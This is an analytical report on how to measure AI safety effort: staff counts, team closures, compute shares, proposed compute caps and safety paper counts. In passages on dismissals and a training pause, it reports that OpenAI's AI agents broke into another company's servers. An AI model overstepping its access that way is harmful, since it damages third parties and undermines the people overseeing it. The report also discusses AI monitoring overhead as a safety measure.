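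Readers objected that McAleese's count covers the staff of safety organisations and misses many people who do safety work elsewhere. It would leave out a university researcher who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary language-model research. One reader named Chinese institutes that McAleese had missed, and said the reader's own centre had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Readers also complained of overcounting. An employee of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned risks from advanced AI. According to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand", including researchers at universities and large AI companies.

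McAleese's coverage improved between the two counts. The 2025 list includes many organisations that already existed in 2022 but weren't in the earlier total. An undercount would not affect the growth rate if both counts missed the same share of the field, but here the share changed. Adding up the 2025 entries founded by 2022 gives about 700 FTEs for that year, roughly 400 technical and 300 non-technical. Using the same list for both dates, the field grew by a factor of about 1.6, much less than 2.75.

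The lower growth factor, 1.6, is probably an underestimate. The 2025 analysis gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic in 2021, the year Anthropic opened. An organisation that had grown tenfold since 2022 would show no growth. The true factor may well lie between 1.6 and 2.75, and either figure means the number of people rose.

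The same assumption could produce false evidence of habituation. Technical organisations founded in 2023 account for 136 FTEs on the list, those founded in 2024 for 83, and those founded in 2025 for 24. This decline is not reliable evidence that interest faded rapidly in response to the AI boom, because older organisations have had longer to hire, the newest ones are the hardest to find, and the list stops in September 2025. Testing for habituation would require the size of each organisation in each year.

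### A count inside four companies

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people who work on AI safety could perhaps fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, reports that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, work full-time on safety.

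The denominator of about 11,000 employees looks about right. OpenAI had some 4,500 employees at the time, and Anthropic had roughly 2,000, according to an earlier column quoted in Olson (2026). That leaves about 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI together, whose headcounts are harder to check.

The number of safety staff is harder to judge because, as Mentat notes, the count comes without a definition of a safety role. It could include alignment researchers, people who try to break a model's safeguards, content moderators and policy staff. Numbers also vary widely between companies, with about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and a reported two or three at xAI.

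Six months earlier, McAleese had listed 85 technical FTEs at three of these companies (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI) and none at xAI. Adding 20 non-technical FTEs at OpenAI and Google DeepMind makes 105. Olson's count of 373 is about 3.6 times as high. Half a year of growth at 21% a year would explain a difference of only about 10%, so unless the companies hired much faster than that, most of the gap must come from wider definitions and staff whom McAleese missed. One reader of the 2025 list believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

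A 3.6-fold gap is larger than even the most generous reading of the growth McAleese measured over three years, so mixing the two counts could produce almost any trend. By one estimate, OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025, and McAleese's 25 FTEs there would be 0.8% of them. Olson's 200 out of 4,500 is 4.4%. Comparing these figures directly would make safety's share of OpenAI's workforce appear to have risen fivefold in half a year. Using the wider definition for the earlier date and the narrower one for the later date would make it appear to have fallen sharply.

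The problem is smaller for the field as a whole, but replacing McAleese's company figures with Olson's would still add 268 people to the 2025 total, an increase of 24%. This increase, which involves no new hiring, is larger than a year's growth at the fitted rate.

Olson's 3.4% could start a useful series if someone repeated the count with the same definition. Even then, rapid hiring at xAI could lower the overall figure while every company's own share rose.

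### How fast safety teams must grow

Three days after the column, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) attributes the figures to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. The workforce would grow by 78%, so OpenAI's safety staff would also have to grow by 78% to keep the same share, whether that share starts at 4.4% or 0.8%.

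The table starts from Olson's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and assumes that the company carries out the plan in full.

| Growth in safety staff | Safety staff at the end | Safety's part of the 3,500 added jobs | Safety's share of 8,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 21% | 242 | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 300 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 78% | 356 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 400 | 5.7% | 5.0% |

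The growth figures in the table are net of departures. If a tenth of the original 200 left during the year, OpenAI would have to hire 176 people, not 156, to reach 356.

OpenAI's workforce grew from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, an average of 78% a year, which is the same rate as in the 2026 plan. The whole safety field has grown much more slowly. The organisations on McAleese's list that existed in 2021 have about 500 FTEs, more than OpenAI's workforce that year. By 2025 the field's 1,100 FTEs equalled little more than a third of OpenAI's workforce. Even if the 500 figure is twice the field's true size in 2021, the ratio of safety staff to OpenAI employees more than halved over the period.

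OpenAI is an extreme case, though, and easy to pick in hindsight. One reader compared McAleese's growth rates with the expansion of several AI companies and the output of machine-learning papers, and guessed that capability research as a whole was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If that is right, technical safety, growing at 21%, is falling behind slowly.

Much of the growth in company workforces is in jobs that have little to do with building more capable models. In March 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson 2026) sorted the open positions at leading AI companies by type. Within a year, sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers install AI, had risen from 18% to 28% of openings at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up 7% of openings at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. Postings are only a rough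 guide to hiring, since one posting may lead to several hires or none.

The break-even growth rate for safety staff depends on the mix of new jobs and on which employees they are compared with. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (an invented number) and its 3,500 new jobs followed the same proportions as its postings, it would add about 980 people in sales and 245 in research. Safety staff would still need to grow by 78% to keep pace with the whole workforce, but only by about 25% to keep pace with researchers. If they grew by 50%, they would become a smaller share of the workforce but increase relative to researchers. The comparison with researchers is the better guide to whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities.

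### Closed teams and departures

News of closed teams is the most concrete support for the claim that safety work is shrinking. A closure reduces the number of safety staff only if the team's members stop doing safety work and nobody replaces them, and the cases at OpenAI differ on both points.

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024) and Jan Leike went to Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also moved to Anthropic that August, citing a wish "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" (Fortune, 2024). A staff count would show three losses for OpenAI but none for the whole field, provided that it treats Safe Superintelligence as a safety organisation.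 Schulman's move may have added some safety work.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI with human-level abilities, closed in October 2024. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy outside the industry, and the other members moved to different teams. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired, lists both Brundage and Leike among safety-focused departures. Both stayed in the field after leaving OpenAI.

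The closure of the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 moved even fewer people. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred all seven employees to other teams, while their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a spokesperson said that the members were doing similar work in their new roles but couldn't say exactly where. If the spokesperson was right, the closure didn't reduce the amount of work being done. It is also debatable how much of that work was safety research, since OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Achiam left the company in July and, according to AInauten, plans to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

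Several other senior people left that summer, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who departed after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The Next Web reported that Saachi Jain became interim head and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Glaese's dual role could give safety staff more influence over research or make them easier to overrule.

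Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports the departures of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who would count as safety staff only under a broad definition. But OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and its second-in-command also left within about a month. The safety departures are therefore weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than they would be if other senior staff had stayed.

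Headcounts can still understate the damage from losing leaders. Training fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of the entire field, yet safety organisations struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise them. Replacing a head of safety with a recent graduate would keep the headcount constant but leave the team with less guidance.

Sources can disagree about whether a safety team has closed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the report, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) added the company's reply that the team remained. To settle the disagreement, one would need to know how many people were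 assessing catastrophic risks before and after July, and whether they still had the time and authority to do it.

Dismissals come closer to a plain loss of safety staff. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on X that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it maintained that the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak said the company objected to Korbak's communication with METR, a non-profit that was investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's servers.

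Three people are about 1.5% of Olson's figure of 200, so ordinary hiring could hide the loss within months. The larger effect may be on those who stayed. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from raising safety concerns. If they were right, the company could have as many safety staff as before but hear fewer concerns from them.

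Some of the most prominent people to leave AI companies did not work on safety. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew 159 million views on X and helped to start a public argument about the dangers of AI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes Coxon as having spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Pretraining is capability research, so the resignation very slightly raised safety staff's share of Anthropic's workforce by reducing the total by one.

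People OpenAI doesn't employ have begun to do safety work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, started in November, in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring on site. A payroll count like Olson's would not include them. McAleese's list already includes these four organisations, with 94 FTEs between them, so adding the visiting assessors to OpenAI's safety staff and then combining the two counts would count the same people twice.

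## Safety's part of AI companies' computing power

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do some safety research, but staff counts leave them out. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 for each hour an agent worked. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

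OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, and argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. A Korean summary, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), puts the labour of the company's agents at 3.1 times that of its people. By that figure, a headcount covers only about a quarter of the company's labour.

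Agents need chips to run on, and so do the experiments they design. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the two inputs combine:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for research and model development, excluding what it uses to serve customers. If safety research follows the same formula and agents quadruple a safety team's labour, the team would progress about 2.1 times as fast with its existing chips. It would progress four times as fast if its supply of chips also quadrupled, although its headcount would be the same in both cases.

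### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two shares may overlap because an AI agent can run a safety experiment, so adding them could count some compute twice.

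The 12% share of compute is a different measure from the share of work led by Claude, which Anthropic reported in the same release. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A task such as writing code can take a lot of work but little compute, so a share of work doesn't indicate a share of compute.

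Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). IT之家 reports that the company also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, so the 6% doesn't represent safety's share of the total effort. For example, a team that checks a model's reasoning for deception might need many people but very few chips.

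A single week's figure can't show a trend, and it may not be typical, because large training runs start and stop. If Anthropic's other R&D had used twice as much compute that week, the same safety work would have made up 3.1% of the total instead of 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also warns that the numbers should shift if companies agree to slow down. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these, which could eventually produce a series over time.

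### The same chips, divided three ways

Safety's 6% share of R&D compute would be a smaller share of total compute, which also includes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so R&D took about 60% of the total. If that split still held in July 2026, safety work used 3.6% of all the company's compute. The split may have changed, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If spending on compute for customers had doubled relative to R&D, the figure would be 2.6%.

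Safety's computing power looks larger when compared with final training runs, the runs that produce the models a company releases, than with all R&D, because these runs are a small part of R&D. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to uses such as trial runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%.

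| Anthropic's safety compute compared with | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | None (Anthropic's estimate) | 6% |
| All compute | R&D is 60% of compute, as in 2025 | 3.6% |
| All compute | Customers use twice as much relative to R&D | 2.6% |
| Final training runs | 9.6% of R&D, as at OpenAI | 63% |
| Final training runs | 22.6% of R&D, as at MiniMax | 27% |

A company could therefore truthfully say that it uses more than half as much compute on safety as on training its models. The claim would be misleading, because most of the work that makes models more capable happens before the final run. R&D compute is the better denominator for judging whether safety research is keeping pace. Denain and Wu note that their figures measure spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer calculations than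 a dollar spent on a final run.

The 6% also allows a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to R&D, and 6% of the R&D share went to safety, safety compute cost about $360 million that quarter. On the less generous split, it cost about $260 million. Both figures are more than a quarter of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in the whole year.

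Anthropic's spending on computing power for safety must have risen since early in the boom. It is now at least $1 billion a year, more than twice the $433 million the company spent on compute for all purposes in 2023. Nobody outside the company knows what share went to safety back then, so the share could have risen or fallen.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", for use over the next four years. The amount was therefore fixed at a fifth of what OpenAI had in mid-2023, before its compute grew enormously, though many people took the promise to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power on an ongoing basis.

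Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that growth from the electrical capacity of the data centres OpenAI rents, and expresses it as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table uses the stock at the end of 2023 to approximate the amount secured that July, which puts the pledge at 20,000 H100s.

| End of year | OpenAI's compute, in H100s | 20,000 H100s as a share | H100s needed for 20% |
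|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% | 340,000 |

OpenAI could have fully kept its promise while the team's share fell by 94%. "Secured" might also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If it had secured 400,000 chips by July 2023, the pledge would have been for 80,000 chips, which is only 4.7% of the stock at the end of 2025. If the pledge instead meant only one year's use of 20,000 chips, spread over the four years, the team would have 5,000 chips at a time, or 0.3% of the 2025 stock.

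By most accounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team didn't get the 20% of compute it was promised, even on a generous reading of the pledge. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never settled how to calculate the 20%. Jan Leike wrote when he left that month that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The pledge became even harder to check after OpenAI spread the team's work across other research groups, because an alignment experiment anywhere in the company could count towards it.

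The refusals are better evidence of fading commitment than the falling percentage, which growth would have caused anyway. But they aren't clear evidence of habituation, because the team was short of chips within months of its creation and OpenAI may never have been ready to give up as much as it announced.

### Is monitoring safety work?

Another 20% figure came from OpenAI in August 2026. The company had begun to monitor its riskiest work more closely, which added about 20% to that work's compute cost, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. The overhead applies only to the monitored work, so it doesn't mean OpenAI spends a fifth of its compute on safety. Even within that work, monitoring makes up about a sixth of the total compute, since it adds about 20 units to every 100.

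Monitoring prevents harm, so it belongs in any total of safety resources. But it is an ongoing task that grows and shrinks with the work being monitored, and it doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to make the next model safer. Including it can substantially change safety's share of a company's compute. For example, a hypothetical company might use 100 units of compute for R&D, including 6 for safety research and 30 for risky work that needs monitoring, plus another 6 units for the monitoring itself. Safety's share of the 106 units would be 5.7% if only research counts and 11.3% if monitoring counts too.

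If the company pauses half of its risky work and leaves those chips idle, safety research rises to 6.8% of the compute in use, but safety research and monitoring together fall to 10.2%, because there is less to monitor. More efficient monitoring would also lower the combined share, without making anyone less safe. Reporting research and monitoring separately avoids both problems.

OpenAI announced a pause of this kind, stopping one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes both steps to the break-in at another company's servers by OpenAI's agents and to early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI received the test results on Astra on 7 August and described its response on 18 August. Companies can evidently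 shift compute much faster than an annual grant budget can change, so compute figures would be a promising place to look for habituation if companies ever publish them regularly. A pause would be easy to miss in those figures, however, because a company can slow capability research without adding any compute to safety.

### Proposed shares

Several recent proposals specify how companies should divide their compute. The most detailed is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project. Under this proposal, companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and a cap would then limit capability research. The proposal illustrates this with a company before and after the change. The percentages are rounded.

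| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to serving customers. "Other R&D" rises only from 4% to 11% of all compute, but because total R&D shrinks, it rises from 6% to 37% of R&D compute. If all "other R&D" were safety research, the company would meet Bengio and colleagues' recommendation that a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety.

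A cap on capability research doesn't require this, however. A company could obey it by using all the freed chips to serve customers. Larsen and Dean mainly want to buy time, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Gan describes another plan from the AI Futures Project that sets separate minimum shares for customers and for safety research whose results others can see. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* would have companies move resources to safer research or to wider use of AI once automated research passed a danger threshold. Since all the resources could go to wider use, this plan, like the cap, doesn't guarantee more safety work.

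*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous writer, proposes that AI companies commit at least 25% of their computing power to safety by the time capabilities reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the share rising further as capabilities pass that level. The ECI combines a model's results on many tests into one score, which the post gives as 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power plants, where safety accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs at the low end.

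The threshold of 205 points is based on a comparison of disasters. The writer puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The writer also assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Starting from $5 billion at 169 points, the damage reaches $700 billion after about seven doublings, at roughly 205 points.

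The author admits that this is heavily simplified, and the nuclear comparison is loose. Much of a power plant's safety spending pays for equipment that contains accidents, which is more like monitoring than research. The author calls 25% a "bad joke" compared with stricter plans, but thinks companies might accept it. A 25% share would still be a large change. If Anthropic's R&D compute quadrupled while safety's share rose from 6% to 25%, its safety compute would have to grow about seventeenfold.

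### Meeting a target on paper

A company could reach 25% much more easily by relabeling other work as safety. The hypothetical company with 106 units of R&D compute needs 26.5 units for safety, and already has 12 if monitoring counts. It could make up the other 14.5 by counting work it would do anyway, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell. A company could also delay having to reach 25% by keeping its strongest models out of the tests that determine their ECI scores.

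The cap in Larsen and Dean's proposal has the same weakness, since a company could pass off capability research as safety research or product development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list this among the loopholes that worry them most, along with using chips outside the company. Mislabelling can happen without deceit, as teams learn to describe their projects in ways that get them the most compute. A company could also get around a cap by training on customers' conversations, so the proposal counts the compute for those conversations as capability work.

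To make relabelling harder, Dean and Larsen classify anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count too much as capability research rather than too little, and they note that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. Strict rules suit a cap on capability work, but they work badly for a minimum safety share because much alignment research also makes models more useful. Under a strict rule, a company could greatly expand its safety work and still fall short of 25%.

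Outside checks would help. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must confirm how a company uses the chips they can see and make sure that it has no others. Dean and Larsen would also have each company describe about 30 projects labelled as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a quarter of that compute were mislabelled, the chance of all 30 projects being correctly labelled would be about 0.02%. If only 5% were mislabelled, the chance would be 21%. Auditors would still have to recognise any mislabelled project in the sample from the company's own description.

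## Safety papers as a share of AI research

Anyone can read a published paper and decide whether it is about safety, whereas auditors who check how a company uses its chips depend on the company's own descriptions. Several groups have each classified thousands of papers this way. Safety's share of AI research appears flat, rising or falling depending on the count.

### An apparently constant 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University runs the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of English-language research on new technologies. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, also about 2%. The yearly number of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, so the field seems to have quadrupled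 without increasing its share of AI research.

That would be possible only if AI research as a whole had also quadrupled in those five years, and nothing suggests that it did. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), found that the number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, a factor of 2.5 in eleven years.

The 2% is almost certainly the share for all six years combined. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022. The 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that total, close to ETO's rounded figure. AI research grew by 121% over that period and safety research by 315%, so safety's yearly share rose by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or 1.9. If both grew at steady rates, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022.

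ETO defines safety broadly, covering bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment, but leaves out most work on privacy and much public-policy research. Georgetown staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules to predict those labels, kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article, and used them to train a model to classify the remaining articles.

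Errors in such a model matter more when the target is rare. If it wrongly labelled 1% of AI articles as safety, that would add about 12,000 articles to the safety count for 2017 to 2022, two fifths of the total. The number of these errors would grow in step with AI research, making safety's share look flatter than it was. Some of ETO's rules also used an article's year of publication, which could have the opposite effect. A rule that treated newer articles as more likely to be about safety would exaggerate the growth in safety articles.

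ETO's Almanac, which now covers 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation for all AI articles gives about 1.85 million, so safety's share over the whole period was about 3%. Growth rates by country show more of the change over those years.

| | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Change in safety's yearly share | Safety's pooled share |
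|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times | 1.2% |

Safety's share rose in all nine countries for which ETO lists both growth rates. China and India, where safety's share is low, produce a growing part of the world's AI papers, which held down the rise in the world share. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses related Georgetown data, warns that counts for recent years are incomplete. A delay that affects safety papers and other AI papers equally would not change safety's share.

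Comparing different editions of these counts is riskier. The 2018–2023 edition attributes 30% of 45,000 safety articles to American organisations, or about 13,500. Comparing that with the newer figure of 11,829 would suggest that American safety research shrank by an eighth, but the newer data show it growing by 66%. The discrepancy probably comes from a change in the records, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations.

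The denominator can shift even more, including between editions of the same report. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives 496,000 AI publications for 2021. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 242,000 for 2022, up 1.1% from the year before, which implies about 240,000 for 2021. Both use Georgetown data. Someone who took the 2021 figure from the older edition and the 2022 figure from the newer one would conclude that AI research had halved, and safety's share would appear to double even if the number of safety papers had stayed the same.

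### Flat and rising at the same conferences

The share of papers on "responsible AI" at major academic AI conferences appears to have stayed flat. Stanford HAI searched the papers accepted at six conferences for keywords related to the term, which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The number of matching papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At each of the four general conferences among the six, these papers made up about 8% of accepted papers in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

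The number of responsible-AI papers at all six conferences grew 4.6-fold between 2019 and 2025, about as fast as the total number of papers accepted at three of those general conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which grew 4.5-fold.

A dataset released in 2026 covers the same three conferences but defines safety more narrowly, and it shows a very different trend. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 into four groups based on their titles and abstracts: safety research on advanced AI and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which included everything else.

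| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety papers made up 4.2% of AI research over all eight years combined, but their annual share rose 25-fold. That multiple depends heavily on 2019, which had only nine safety papers, so a single misclassified paper would change the starting share by a ninth. The almost ninefold rise from 2022, the last year before the AI boom, is a more reliable figure.

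The missing NeurIPS papers are unlikely to reverse the rise. If NeurIPS added 6,000 papers in 2026 and only 6.1% of them were about safety, as in 2025, the share for the year would still be 7.6%.

There is no clear sign of habituation either. The number of safety papers accepted at the three conferences rose by 53 in 2023, 269 in 2024 and 374 in 2025. Safety's marginal share, or its share of the increase in all accepted papers, was 3.3%, 11.8% and 11.2% in those years. The growth rate of safety papers fell from 266% in 2024 to 101% in 2025, but growth rates usually fall once a field is no longer tiny.

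The difference in definitions explains much of the contrast with Stanford HAI's flat 8%, since narrow safety can grow within a broad category whose share stays constant if other topics lose share. The two methods probably also pick out partly different papers. If the broad count included every paper in the narrow one, all the other topics together would have dropped from more than 7% of accepted papers to about 2%. That seems unlikely, because Stanford HAI finds that papers on fairness, privacy and transparency have all become more numerous. A keyword search misses safety papers that use unexpected words, while a language model may wrongly count papers whose abstracts mention safety only in passing.

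The narrow count also includes some research that fits the broad definition better. Of its 2,328 safety papers, 298 are about adversarial robustness, or making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Another 457 are about alignment training, which can make a model more useful to customers as well as safer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers.

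Counts of conference papers also leave out the large part of safety research that appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. If safety researchers who used to write blog posts started submitting their work to conferences, safety's share of accepted papers would rise without any additional research.

### A smaller part from safety organisations

A second analysis of the same dataset searched each safety paper's author affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did (the text of another 45 was unavailable). The number of papers with a link rose thirtyfold, while their share fell from 56% to 16%.

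Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the later years also show a drop. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text have a link to a listed organisation or funder. For the years before 2026 combined, the share was about a third (450 of 1,350), and in 2026 it was about half that. Some of the drop may be due to new organisations missing from the list. The search also misses an estimated 10% of affiliations.

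Safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder rose from 0.2% of all accepted papers in 2019 (5 of 2,701) to 1.3% in 2026 (150 of 11,979). Their share of all safety papers fell over the same period because other researchers took up the subject even faster, increasing the number of safety papers without a link from 4 to 804.

This fall should reassure anyone worried about habituation, because safety organisations are publishing more than ever and most of the growth in safety papers comes from people outside the traditional safety field. Grant totals would leave out much of that growth. Only 120 of the papers acknowledge Coefficient Giving, under its old name Open Philanthropy, and no other charitable funder on the list appears in more than 10.

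### What AI companies publish

AI companies choose what to publish, which makes shares based on their papers harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A language model estimated from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then fitted a curve to each company's results to see how safety's share changed over time.

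Safety papers' share of research rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone who judged only recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. The author also suggested a more innocent explanation for Anthropic's decline, that its product teams had begun to publish more.

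A reader pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment website, which the study had not searched, and listed 15 examples. If Anthropic's main blog had 30 posts in a year, 10 of them about safety, adding 15 safety posts from the other site would raise the safety share from 33% to 56%. If most of the missing posts are recent, their absence could explain the whole decline. The author accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

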